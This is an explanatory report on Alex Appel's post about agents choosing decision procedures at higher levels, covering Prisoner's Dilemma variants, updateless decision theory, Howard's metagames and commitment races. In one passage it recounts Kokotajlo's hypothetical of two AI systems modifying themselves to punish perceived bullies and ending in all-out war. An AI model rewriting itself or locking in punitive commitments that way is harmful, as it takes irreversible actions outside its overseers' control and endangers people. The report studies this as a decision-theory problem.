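# "Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory": Alex Appel's 2021 post on agents that choose how they decide

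## The post, its author and the games it uses

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* is a post that the researcher Alex Appel published on the forum LessWrong on 2 July 2021, under the pseudonym Diffractor. Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. In the textbook setting, players pick their actions without seeing what the others pick. In Appel's setting, each player can look into the other's mind, or read the other's source code if the players are programs, and so can choose a way of deciding instead of an action. Appel sorts these ways of deciding into levels. The scheme works when one player is a level above the other, but it doesn't accommodate two players at the same level.

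Appel's post opens with the sentence "This is not a success post." It is a rough draft of problems that had been around for some time, written up so that Appel and others could refer back to them. The same framework had kept coming up when Appel thought about programs that read each other, and about what updateless decision theory (a view about choosing policies in advance) does when it plays against itself. Appel writes that the framework made it possible to state some problems crisply but did not lead to much progress on them, and that it "might be a bad framework for thinking about things". The post contains definitions, examples and difficulties, but no formal proofs.

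Two pieces of evidence connect the pseudonym Diffractor with the name Alex Appel. The first is a later paper on a different subject, Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Its title page lists Alexander Appel as first author, and its forum announcement lists Diffractor. The second comes from a series of posts on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents when none of their hypotheses fully describes the real world. The first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, is by Diffractor and Vanessa. When Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed Vanessa Kosoy about the series on his podcast, he gave her co-author's name as Alex Appel. Abram Demski, who wrote an essay on a closely related problem in 2019, did not write the post on higher-level game theory.

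### Four games

Appel takes examples from four two-player games and describes the games in words. Some of the numbers in this report come from other people, and the rest are simple values that fit Appel's descriptions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Hofstadter (1985) sent twenty friends a letter inviting them to play it for real money. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 dollars, and if both defect, each gets 1 dollar. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

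| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. Against a defector, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0, so defection is the best response to either action. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, even though both players would rather have 3 than 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the same reasoning holds whenever a lone defector gets the most, followed by two cooperators, two defectors and a lone cooperator. Some writers also require mutual cooperation to pay more than players would average by taking turns to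 exploit each other. Hofstadter's sums meet this condition, since mutual cooperation pays 3 and taking turns would average 2.5.

People have argued over whether the equilibrium is the right answer since the game was devised. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of such a game, and the players did not always defect. Flood and Dresher thought the result was evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. John Nash replied, in comments on their draft, that behaviour over a hundred linked rounds does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

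Chicken has two drivers heading for each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the best response depends on what the other driver does. Going straight is better against a driver who swerves (4 rather than 3), and swerving is better against one who goes straight (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each favours the driver who goes straight, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each driver decides by tossing a fair coin. Each gets 2 on average, and they crash one time in four. A driver who knows nothing about the other can guarantee at least 1 by swerving.

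In Matching Pennies the players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, Even gets +1 and Odd gets −1. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed.

The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third button, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, both players get −100 if either presses it (*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, LessWrong, 2025). Against an opponent whose move is already settled, pressing Nuke never beats the alternatives, and it ties with them only if the opponent has pressed it too. This tie makes mutual nuking a weak Nash equilibrium, since neither player can do better by switching alone. Yudkowsky's point is that nobody would have a reason to press Nuke against a rock. A player has a reason only when they expect the opponent to give way to a threat. The button matters because of what a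 player might *plan* to do with it, and a table of payoffs for actions doesn't show plans.

### From loops to fixed points

Suppose both coins in Matching Pennies show heads. Even has won, but Odd's best response to heads is tails. Even then does better by switching to tails, Odd switches back to heads, and Even follows, which returns them to where they started. Whatever the coins show, one player has lost and would rather have turned their own coin over, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. Appel begins with this loop. If each player has a *reaction function*, a rule that gives the player's action for each action the other might take, and the two rules are fed into each other, the actions may never settle.

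The usual solution is to let the players randomise. Let p be the probability that Even shows heads, and q the probability that Odd does. Even's average payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Even therefore does better with heads when q is above one half and with tails when q is below it. When q is exactly one half, every choice of p gives Even the same average payoff. Odd does better with heads when p is below one half and with tails when p is above it, and is indifferent when p is exactly one half. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, which gives both players an average payoff of zero.

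This works far beyond Matching Pennies. Each of Appel's players can read the other's plan, meaning the probabilities, but not the random bits that will turn the plan into an action. Write f for Even's reaction function and g for Odd's. Together they map a pair of plans (p, q) to the revised pair (f(q), g(p)). The possible pairs fill a square, and the map takes this square to itself. If f and g are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one *fixed point*, a pair that the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, neither player revises their plan after reading the other's.

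Best response is not continuous, so proving that an equilibrium exists takes a slightly stronger theorem. As q passes one half, Even's best response jumps from "always tails" to "always heads". Kakutani's theorem covers this case by letting the map return a set of answers, provided each set has no gaps and the map's graph includes its boundary. At q = ½ the set contains every p from 0 to 1, including the equilibrium value.

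Replacing the set with a single choice can leave the game without an equilibrium. In *My take on higher-order game theory*, a forum user named Nisan, who credits the ideas to Diffractor's post and thanks Alex Appel for discussions, considers what happens if Even always plays heads when indifferent. Even then never produces the half-and-half plan that would keep Odd indifferent, so there is no equilibrium. Nisan responds by doubting that a real agent could ever know it was exactly on the boundary. The agent would keep computing its belief to more decimal places, and tiny errors would supply the randomness.

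When a fixed point exists, the theorems don't provide a way to reach it, and Appel warns that repeated revision may not get there. For example, if Even copies Odd's probability, so that f(q) = q, and Odd does the reverse of Even, so that g(p) = 1 − p, then both rules are continuous and their only fixed point is (½, ½). If the players start from (0.9, 0.9) and both revise at once, their plans go to (0.9, 0.1), then (0.1, 0.1), then (0.1, 0.9), and back to (0.9, 0.9). This cycle repeats for ever, and the plans never get any closer to the fixed point.

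There can also be too many fixed points. If two copiers play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperating with whatever probability the other does, every pair with p = q is a fixed point. These range from certain defection, where each player gets 1, to certain cooperation, where each gets 3. Choosing among them requires something beyond the two reaction functions.

### Appel's objection to best response

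The two copiers also show that the fixed-point argument does not require anyone to maximise anything. It works for any continuous reaction functions. Nash equilibria are the fixed points when both players use the rule Appel calls argmax, under which each player takes the other's plan q as given and chooses the plan p that maximises their own expected payoff u(p, q).

In that calculation, p ranges over every option while q stays fixed. The player in effect assumes that it could switch to any other plan without the opponent noticing or responding. Appel calls this "extremely questionable" because the set-up lets both players read each other's minds, so the opponent would see the new plan too.

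In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an argmax player does worse against a copier than it could. It treats the copier's current probability of cooperating, q, as fixed, and finds that defecting is worth 1 + 4q while cooperating is worth 3q. Defecting is better for every q, so the argmax player defects, the copier reads this and defects too, and each gets 1. A player with the same information about the copier's plan who let q vary with its own probability of cooperating, p, would see that certain cooperation brings 3 and certain defection brings 1, and would cooperate.

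Appel's complaint doesn't apply to the case Nash equilibrium was made for. If two people write down their moves and seal them in envelopes, neither can react to the other's change of mind, so it is correct to hold the other's move fixed. Appel objects to using the same test when players can read each other's plans and revise their own in response. I think this objection holds up, because the test holds the other player's move fixed when that player could revise it.

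If players can read each other's plans, they might also be able to read each other's *decision procedures*, the rules that turn a player's information about the other into an action. Appel suggests that it is often easier to know how an opponent decides than to know what the opponent will do. Knowing the procedure requires only a copy of the source code, but knowing the output requires someone to run it, and even a short program can run for a very long time. If the output depends on what the program finds in its reader, predicting it also involves the reader's own computation. A player who wants to exploit a procedure must still work out what it would do in each case that matters. But the code exists before anyone has moved, so a player can take the other's procedure into account when choosing its own.

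### Programs that read each other, and policies chosen in advance

Researchers had studied a precise version of this situation long before Appel's post. In a *program game*, each player submits a program. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. LaVictoire et al. (2014) trace the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who both found a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair of copies is an equilibrium of the program game, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But one extra space in either program's code is enough to prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*,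 Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) removed the need for identical code by building programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Filan interviewed in AXRP episode 49 (2026), works on programs that simulate each other.

*Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma moves first, but has read the agent's code and cooperates only if the agent will cooperate in return. Once the agent sees that the opponent has cooperated, defecting would give it 5 and cooperating would give it 3. Judged in advance, though, a policy of defecting yields 1, because the opponent would defect too, while a policy of returning cooperation yields 3. A UDT agent therefore cooperates even after seeing the opponent's move. This reasoning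 is straightforward because the opponent's rule was fixed before the agent picked its policy. If the opponent is another UDT agent choosing its policy by the same reasoning, neither agent can take the other's policy as already fixed.

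## Building the levels and running two procedures against each other

Appel's levels differ in what a player can treat as settled when it chooses. A driver who picks a direction without seeing the other car treats nothing as settled. A driver who watches the other car first can treat its direction as settled and respond to it. A driver who knows how the other will respond can treat that response as settled and choose a direction accordingly.

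To make this exact, call the players A and B, and write A₀ and B₀ for their sets of actions. An arrow stands for a function, so B₀ → A₀ is the set of all rules that take one of B's actions and return one of A's. These rules are A's reaction functions, and they make up level 1:

A₁ = B₀ → A₀

A single rule in *Confusions re* then generates every level above that:

Aₙ₊₂ = Bₙ₊₁ → Aₙ

For both A and B, a strategy at level 2 or higher takes the opponent's strategy from one level below as input and returns one of the player's own strategies from two levels below.

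| Level | Type for player A | What player A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ | Acts without looking |
| 1 | B₀ → A₀ | Sees B's action and responds to it |
| 2 | B₁ → A₀ | Sees how B reacts, and picks an action that takes advantage of it |
| 3 | B₂ → A₁ | Sees how B picks actions, and commits to a way of reacting that gives B an incentive |
| 4 | B₃ → A₂ | Sees how B sets incentives, and commits to a way of picking actions that leads B to set different ones |

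Appel points out that people thinking about games reach level 4 naturally. A government that refuses on principle to pay ransoms is reasoning at about this level, since it wants potential kidnappers to see that threatening it is pointless.

The number of strategies grows very quickly. With two actions per player, there are 4 strategies at level 1 and 16 at level 2. Level 3 has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, because each strategy assigns one of four reaction functions to each of the opponent's 16 possible level-2 strategies. Level 4 is too large to write out as a table, though a short program can still describe a particular level-4 strategy.

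### Unwinding

Suppose A has a level-4 strategy a₄ and B has a level-3 strategy b₃. Feeding them to each other goes like this:

1. a₄ takes b₃ and returns a level-2 strategy, a₂.
2. b₃ takes a₂ and returns a reaction function, b₁.
3. a₂ takes b₁ and returns an action, a₀.
4. b₁ takes a₀ and returns an action, b₀.

The result is the pair of actions (a₀, b₀). Each step before the last lowers the higher player's strategy by two levels, which leaves it one level below the other player's. The last step turns the one remaining reaction function into an action. Only one move is possible at each step. At the start, for example, b₃ can't take a₄ as input, because b₃ only accepts level-2 strategies. If the higher strategy starts at level n, the process ends after n steps.

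Two strategies that start one level apart always lead to a single pair of actions, whereas two reaction functions fed into each other can loop. Below, the *leader* is the player who starts a level higher, and the *follower* is the other player. The player at the even-numbered level commits to an action and the player at the odd-numbered level reacts to it, so the leader doesn't always act first.

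### What the leader gains

The simplest case is Chicken, with a level-2 leader and a level-1 follower who plays the best response to whatever the leader does. The leader can work out in advance that if it swerves, the follower will go straight and the leader will get 1, but if it goes straight, the follower will swerve and the leader will get 4. So it goes straight, and the follower gets 1. In Appel's version, the leader rips off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see.

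Leading helps only because the follower gives way. Against a level-1 opponent whose rule is to go straight no matter what, the level-2 player does best to swerve, for 1 rather than 0. A level-3 player that sees its level-2 opponent would do this can exploit it by returning the reaction function "always go straight", which is like putting a rock on its own accelerator. The level-2 player swerves, and now the level-3 player gets the 4.

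In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a level-2 leader gains nothing from its position. Its level-1 opponent's best response is to defect whatever it sees, so the leader defects too and each gets 1. Economists call this arrangement, in which the leader acts and the follower makes its best response, Stackelberg leadership. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, start from its failure in this game and let the follower act first, after the leader has announced how it will react. That is a level-3 player facing a level-2 player. If the leader's reactions involve no chance, it has four rules to choose from, and the follower picks its best action against each:

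| Leader's reaction function | Follower's best action | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the follower | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of the follower | Defect | 0 | 5 |

Copying is the leader's best choice. The unwinding takes three steps: the leader's strategy returns "copy", the follower's strategy takes "copy" and returns "cooperate", and "copy" takes "cooperate" and returns "cooperate". Appel uses the same example. Both players cooperate even though each maximises its own payoff throughout.

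But the leader can do better than 3 if it can randomize its reactions. Suppose it always defects against a defector, but cooperates with a cooperator only with probability r. A follower who cooperates gets 3r on average, and one who defects gets 1, so cooperating is better when r is above one third. The leader then averages 3r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 2r, which rises as r falls. With r = 0.34, the leader averages 4.32 and the follower 1.02. By bringing r closer to one third, the leader can get as close as it likes to 4.33, while the follower gets barely more than the 1 it could have had by defecting. The players' total drops from 6 to about 5.33.

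Babajanyan and colleagues doubt that people would accept a margin that thin. They compare it with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People regularly turn down very small shares, even though a small share is better than nothing.

They also ask what stops the leader from breaking its promise once the follower has cooperated. With these payoffs, a leader who promised to copy gains 2 by defecting instead. A leader who promised to cooperate only a third of the time would average 4.33 by keeping its promise, so defecting gains it just 0.67. If breaking a promise damages the leader's reputation, a modest loss could be enough to hold it to the exploitative promise but not to the fair one. In Appel's construction, the leader can't break its promise, because once its strategy has returned a reaction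 function, the unwinding applies that function.

The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma gives the leader a harsher option. A level-3 leader facing a level-2 best responder can return the rule "defect if they cooperate, fire if they defect". The follower now gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates and the leader gets 5. The threat removes a guarantee the follower had in the ordinary game, where it could always defect and be sure of at least 1, so the leader had to offer it more than that.

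A level-4 player can respond to this, because it chooses the level-2 strategy that the threatener will see. Suppose A is at level 4, and B, at level 3, returns whichever reaction function gets B the most against the strategy A presents. If A presents an ordinary best responder, B threatens and A gets 0. A can instead present the strategy "cooperate with a copier, defect against every other rule". If B threatens anyway, A defects, B's rule makes B fire, and B gets −100. Copying gets B 3 and any other rule gets it at most 1, so B copies and both players get 3. Appel calls level 4 the tier of refusing to react to incentives.

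The refusal works because B adjusts to what A presents. Against an opponent that would threaten regardless, A loses 100 by refusing and nothing by giving in, so a level-4 player has reason to check, before it refuses, whether its opponent adjusts.

The same position also lets A make a threat. A can present the strategy "defect against any rule that answers defection with cooperation, and fire against every other rule". B then gets 0 if it returns "always cooperate" and −100 if it returns a rule that answers defection in any other way. B therefore gives in, and A gets 5. A level-4 player that cares only about its own payoff prefers this to the fair result, where it gets 3. Moving up a level can protect a player from threats, but it doesn't make the player fair.

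### A single agent and its environment

Appel relates these levels to the problem of one agent acting in a world, where much of the world can count as an opponent with a very simple strategy. The sun is at level 0 because it rises whatever anyone does. A virus population responds to the drug a doctor chooses, so it is at level 1.

An agent that acts many times needs a *policy*, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. Its *environment* is a rule that takes the same history plus the latest action and returns the next observation. The higher levels build on these two rules.

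| Level | Agent's side | Environment's side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy: history → action | Environment: history → observation |
| 2 | Planning process: environment → policy | Policy-dependent environment: policy → environment |
| 3 | Policy selection: policy-dependent environment → policy | Planning process → environment |

A policy and an environment are both at level 1. Each depends only on what has already happened, so they can run in time order without the circular dependence that can arise between two reaction functions. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the history gets one step longer.

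Level 2 matches the game levels only loosely. By the rule for games, a level-2 strategy should return a single action, but a planning process returns a whole policy. Appel notes that one can also write the planning process as a function that takes an environment and a history and returns the next action. This makes it look more like an ordinary agent, which thinks about the world it is in and then acts.

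A chess program that searches for good moves is roughly a planning process. A policy-dependent environment changes according to how the agent *would* act. One example is the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that reads an agent's code and cooperates only if the agent would cooperate in return. When a planning process runs against a policy-dependent environment, the circularity returns, because the policy and the environment each depend on the other. Appel says that agents avoid this circularity in practice because they don't know exactly which environment they are in, so they pick a policy that does well across a mixture of simple ones.

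UDT belongs one level up, with policy selection. A UDT agent takes as given how the code-reading opponent's move depends on the agent's own policy, rather than the move itself, so it adopts the policy of returning cooperation. The opponent reads that policy and cooperates, and the agent cooperates in return. This is a level-3 strategy unwinding against a level-2 strategy, as when the leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma chose to copy.

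So the usual account of UDT, like the other worked cases, avoids circularity by assuming that the agent is one level above whatever it faces. An environment one level above the agent would work out how the agent plans, for instance which shortcuts it takes when it can't search every possibility, and then exploit them. Appel says this idea has hardly come up in practice. The assumption is harmless when the other side is a rock, a virus or a simple code-reader, but when two UDT agents face each other, it would require each to be one level above the other.

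### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard had built nearly the same hierarchy more than fifty years earlier. He introduced *metagames* in 1966 and developed them in his book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). Howard forms a metagame by replacing one player's strategies with all the rules for responding to the other players' strategies. The operation can then be repeated on the new game for any player. With two players, alternating the operation between them produces exactly Appel's types. Howard's theory also has a counterpart to unwinding. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, describes an operator that applies one player's response rule to the others' strategies, which turns a set of metagame strategies into a set of strategies for the game one level below.

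The political theorist Taylor works through the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Possibility of Cooperation*. If only player 2 has reaction functions, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If player 1 then gets the 16 rules for responding to player 2's four reaction functions, the new game has three equilibria. Both players defect in one of them, while in the other two player 2 copies player 1's move and both cooperate.

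Howard expected the players to settle on one equilibrium, in which player 1 cooperates with a copier and defects against every other reaction function. This rule is the best response to each of player 2's four options. Defecting gives player 1 a higher payoff against unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection or a player who does the opposite. Cooperating with a copier yields 3, while defecting yields 1. If player 2 expects player 1 to follow this rule, its best choice is to copy, and it is then reasoning the same way as Appel's level-3 leader.

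According to Taylor, Howard also proved that every equilibrium outcome of a higher metagame is already an equilibrium outcome once each player has had one turn at reacting. With two players, that means level 2 against level 1. One can therefore examine the outcomes directly instead of building the levels. In Ille's version, the loosest test counts an outcome as stable for a player if the player has no strategy that guarantees a better result whatever the others do.

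In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore pass for both players, but an outcome that leaves someone with 0 fails. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma nobody can guarantee more than −100, because the opponent might fire. Every outcome passes, including the fair one and both of the extorted ones. The level-4 player's options, to refuse a threat or to make one, thus led to results that were already equilibria further down. A higher level lets a player select among these outcomes, but it doesn't add to them. (Howard's result covers rules that involve no chance, so it doesn't cover the leader who rewards cooperation a third of the time.)

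The game theorist Anatol Rapoport announced that Howard had resolved the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but others disagreed. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that a player who uses metagame reasoning, or anything else, to persuade the other to cooperate can then do better by defecting. Both players know this, so they face another choice with the same structure and the same bad equilibrium as the original dilemma. In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Howard called his solution "descriptive, not normative". It shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full metagame, which could help explain why people cooperate. It doesn't show that cooperating is rational for a player in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the claim Robinson's argument is strongest against.

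Taylor rejected the theory as an account of the one-shot game for a more basic reason. The players choose independently, so however much they reason about reactions, each must pick an action without knowing the other's. Having a referee collect their conditional strategies and work out the result would amount to letting one player choose after the other. And if the players could make binding agreements, they could agree to cooperate and would not need metagames. Babajanyan and colleagues likewise find that Howard's approach tacitly assumes players will carry out the reactions they announce.

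These objections are weaker against Appel's version, because Appel openly changes the game. The players can read each other's procedures, and the procedure that the opponent reads is the one that runs. A player who wins the other's cooperation by showing it a copying rule can't then switch to defection, and Robinson's argument depended on that switch. Another of Taylor's criticisms still applies in full. Howard's solution works only when one player's strategies are a level above the other's, and Taylor found that asymmetry partly arbitrary. If both players adopt the rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates", the rules alone don't determine what either of them does.

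## Where the levels fail: equals, loops and commitment races

Two players who each cooperate only if the other does are both at level 1, and players at the same level cause trouble at every higher level too. If both drivers in Chicken have level-2 strategies, each strategy needs a reaction function as its input, but the other driver's strategy is also level 2, so the unwinding can't start. At level 1 the unwinding can start, but it may never stop. For example, if both drivers use best response as their reaction function and both begin by swerving, each sees the other swerve and switches to going straight, then sees the other going straight and switches back.

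### Equals have no order of play

*Confusions re* considers giving each player two strategies, from neighbouring levels. In Chicken, A and B would each have a level-2 strategy, which picks the best action against the opponent's reaction function, and a level-1 strategy, which best responds to the opponent's action. This lets the unwinding begin, but it can start with either player. If it starts with A's level-2 strategy, A goes straight and B swerves, and if it starts with B's, the result is reversed.

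| Strategies in use | A does | B does | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's level 2, B's level 1 | Straight | Swerve | 4, 1 |
| B's level 2, A's level 1 | Swerve | Straight | 1, 4 |
| Each acts as if it leads | Straight | Straight | 0, 0 |

Each player prefers the order in which it leads, and the construction gives no way to choose between the two orders. Sometimes both orders produce the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players cooperate whoever leads if each has a level-3 strategy that returns the copying rule and a level-2 strategy that makes the best response to it. But if leaders may randomise their reactions, the outcome again depends on the order, because the leader takes nearly all of the gain from cooperating.

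A player might instead find out which level the opponent is on and play one level higher. If both do this, A's level must equal B's plus one and B's must equal A's plus one, so A's level would have to be two higher than itself. Two identical agents would keep raising their levels forever. A highest permitted level would stop this, but both would end up on it as equals.

With three players, a loop can occur even when one player is a level above the others. Suppose A is at level 2 and B and C are at level 1. A's strategy has the type B₁ × C₁ → A₀, so it maps both opponents' reaction functions to an action. B's reaction function has the type A₀ × C₀ → B₀, because B responds to both of the others. Once A has acted, B and C each still need to know what the other does. If B wants to match C and C wants to differ from B, they are playing Matching Pennies and may loop. If A can't predict how B and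 C will end up, it can't work out which action is best for it. Putting the three players on three different levels doesn't help, because a strategy in Appel's scheme needs both opponents' strategies from the level directly below.

### Racing to commit

Appel counts the ladder's clear picture of *commitment races* as one of its virtues. In these contests, each player gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may bind themselves too early. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had described the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which is concerned with agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Appel's best responders fit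 both descriptions, since they throw away the steering wheel at level 2 and swerve at level 1 for a driver who has done so.

Each agent in such a race gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so being "first" has little to do with the clock. Suppose A commits on Monday to going straight, and B commits to the same thing on Friday without having heard of A or thought about what A might do. They crash, because neither commitment influenced the other. If B had instead worked out on Sunday what A was going to do, B would have had reason to swerve, even though A had not yet done anything.

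In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A could use all of it, B could use only 50 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3, which is two thirds of each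 one's maximum. If A insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, their claims add up to about 116.7 units, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are capable enough to see this coming and make better commitments. The agents would do best as a group if they all learned more first, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little. He wasn't certain the problem was big, though by September 2020 he considered it among the most important things to think about.

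### UDT against UDT

Earlier in 2019, Demski reached much the same problem in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* by asking what happens when updateless agents meet. Because a UDT agent settles its policy in advance, an ordinary agent has to respond to it. In Chicken, a UDT agent can therefore bully an ordinary agent, or commit to ignoring bullies. Demski sums up UDT's aim as "It wants to move first in every game." He then corrects this slightly, saying that it wants the *option* of moving first, since an agent that decides early can always decide to wait.

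A UDT agent would also like to know how everyone else will react to its policy. When two UDT agents face each other, each has to study the other to choose well, but each wants to fix its choice before learning anything about the other. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Moving up a level makes this worse. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action because there are far more policies. An agent that wants others to take its commitment into account must also decide quickly and in a simple, predictable way. In Demski's view, two people trying to settle their policies early have the same coordination problem as two people trying to settle their actions late, but with more options and less time to think.

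Demski suspects that agents have to learn about each other before they can coordinate. UDT coordinates well with itself because a single agent decides in advance for all the situations it might end up in, using one set of starting beliefs. Two different agents have no reason to start from the same beliefs, and if they refuse to learn, they can't find out where they differ. Demski still thinks it is worth being updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. The difficulty is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about things one could work out by thinking, such as what another agent's program will do. Thinking for longer is a way of learning, and UDT isn't supposed to let what it learns change its policy.

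In the comments, Demski also described a step of what would become Appel's ladder. He said an agent facing a best responder should choose the response function that gets the best reaction from its more naive opponent, rather than automatically using best response itself. Both players can't do this at once, he added, because a player would then do better to move to "yet another meta level". He expected such moves to make it harder, if anything, for players to settle on one equilibrium.

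### Refusing to reward bullies

One commenter on Demski's essay argued that opponents can't take advantage of UDT's longer thinking. In the commenter's version, UDT is a program that looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is at least this much", and takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Against a madman who will go straight whatever happens, the program swerves. The commenter thought that a clever opponent who *turns itself into* a madman is a different case, because if UDT would crash into such an opponent, the opponent could foresee this while still sane and would have no reason to go mad.

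Wei Dai, who originated UDT, asked the commenter to imagine playing Chicken against this program when it has vastly more computing power than its opponent. Wei Dai said that he would go straight. The program would find this out by simulating him and conclude that swerving was its best option. The commenter agreed that it would swerve. The program loses because its extra computing power lets it prove what its opponent will do, and it then treats this as a fact that its own choice can't affect. To deter such an opponent, it would have to prove that he goes straight and still not treat this as fixed when choosing. Wei Dai called this logical updatelessness and said that nobody knew how to do it in general.

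Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races is to refuse bullies just often enough that they gain nothing by bullying. Suppose he and another agent are splitting 10 dollars. He considers 5 each fair, but the other agent demands 6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. He would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the other agent would average slightly less than 5 dollars and would have done better to ask for 5. This also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the other agent sincerely thinks 6 is its fair share, they get nothing about one time in six, which is much milder than the war in Kokotajlo's example.

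The same idea can work in Chicken. A driver facing an opponent committed to going straight could go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time. The opponent would then average slightly less than the 3 it would get if both swerved. The first driver would average about 0.75, when it could have had 1 by always swerving. It also has to decide that mutual swerving is the fair result to defend.

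Wei Dai doubted that this amounts to a theory. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, and Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a general decision theory, even informally. He had been working on the problem on and off since 2009, and thought others had got stuck at roughly the same place. He thought it plausible that the answer is just for everyone to race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He had meant to describe properties a solution would need. Kokotajlo expected properly rational agents to handle these cases well, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build will be rational in this sense.

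Refusal also deters only an opponent that takes it into account before committing. If the opponent has already locked in its demand because it expected most others to give way, refusing hurts both sides and can't change the demand. The opponent can use the same reasoning in reverse and resolve never to lower its demand for those who refuse.

### What updatelessness costs

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that being updateless can cause the clash in these races, though people sometimes suggest that superintelligent agents will avoid them by being updateless. The payoffs for Chicken show how the clash can happen. Suppose a driver can either commit at once to going straight or wait to see what the other driver has done. Let p be the probability that the other driver waits too. Committing gives a payoff of 4 against a driver who waits and then swerves, and 0 against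 one who has also committed. Waiting gives 1 against a committed driver and, if two drivers who wait both end up swerving, 3 against another who waits. On average, committing is worth 4p and waiting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so committing is better whenever p is above one half. If each driver thinks that the other will probably wait, both commit, as UDT recommends, and they crash.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn something and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this, but said the agent must still decide in advance which future actions should depend on what it learns. Letting an action depend on the opponent's behaviour helps the agent avoid crashes, but it also gives the opponent a way to steer it. The best degree of dependence varies with the agent's starting beliefs, so agents with different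 beliefs may choose policies that clash.

Greater intelligence might not help, because the other side may be getting more intelligent too. A program that improves at Go will eventually beat every human, but it won't get any better at beating a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining could be similar, since more capable agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a bit more for themselves.

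One commenter suggested that agents should stay updateless about what they observe but update on their own calculations. Such agents would never have a reason to stop thinking, which should prevent the worst effects of commitment races, though the commenter accepted that they would miss some gains. Soto replied that other agents might not do the same, and that an agent that expected its opponent to keep thinking and respond sensibly could profit by committing before thinking.

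Deciding to be updateless may not even bring the advantages of a commitment. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve, because someone who merely intends to do something could still decide otherwise. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and was later glad that he'd had no way to bind himself.

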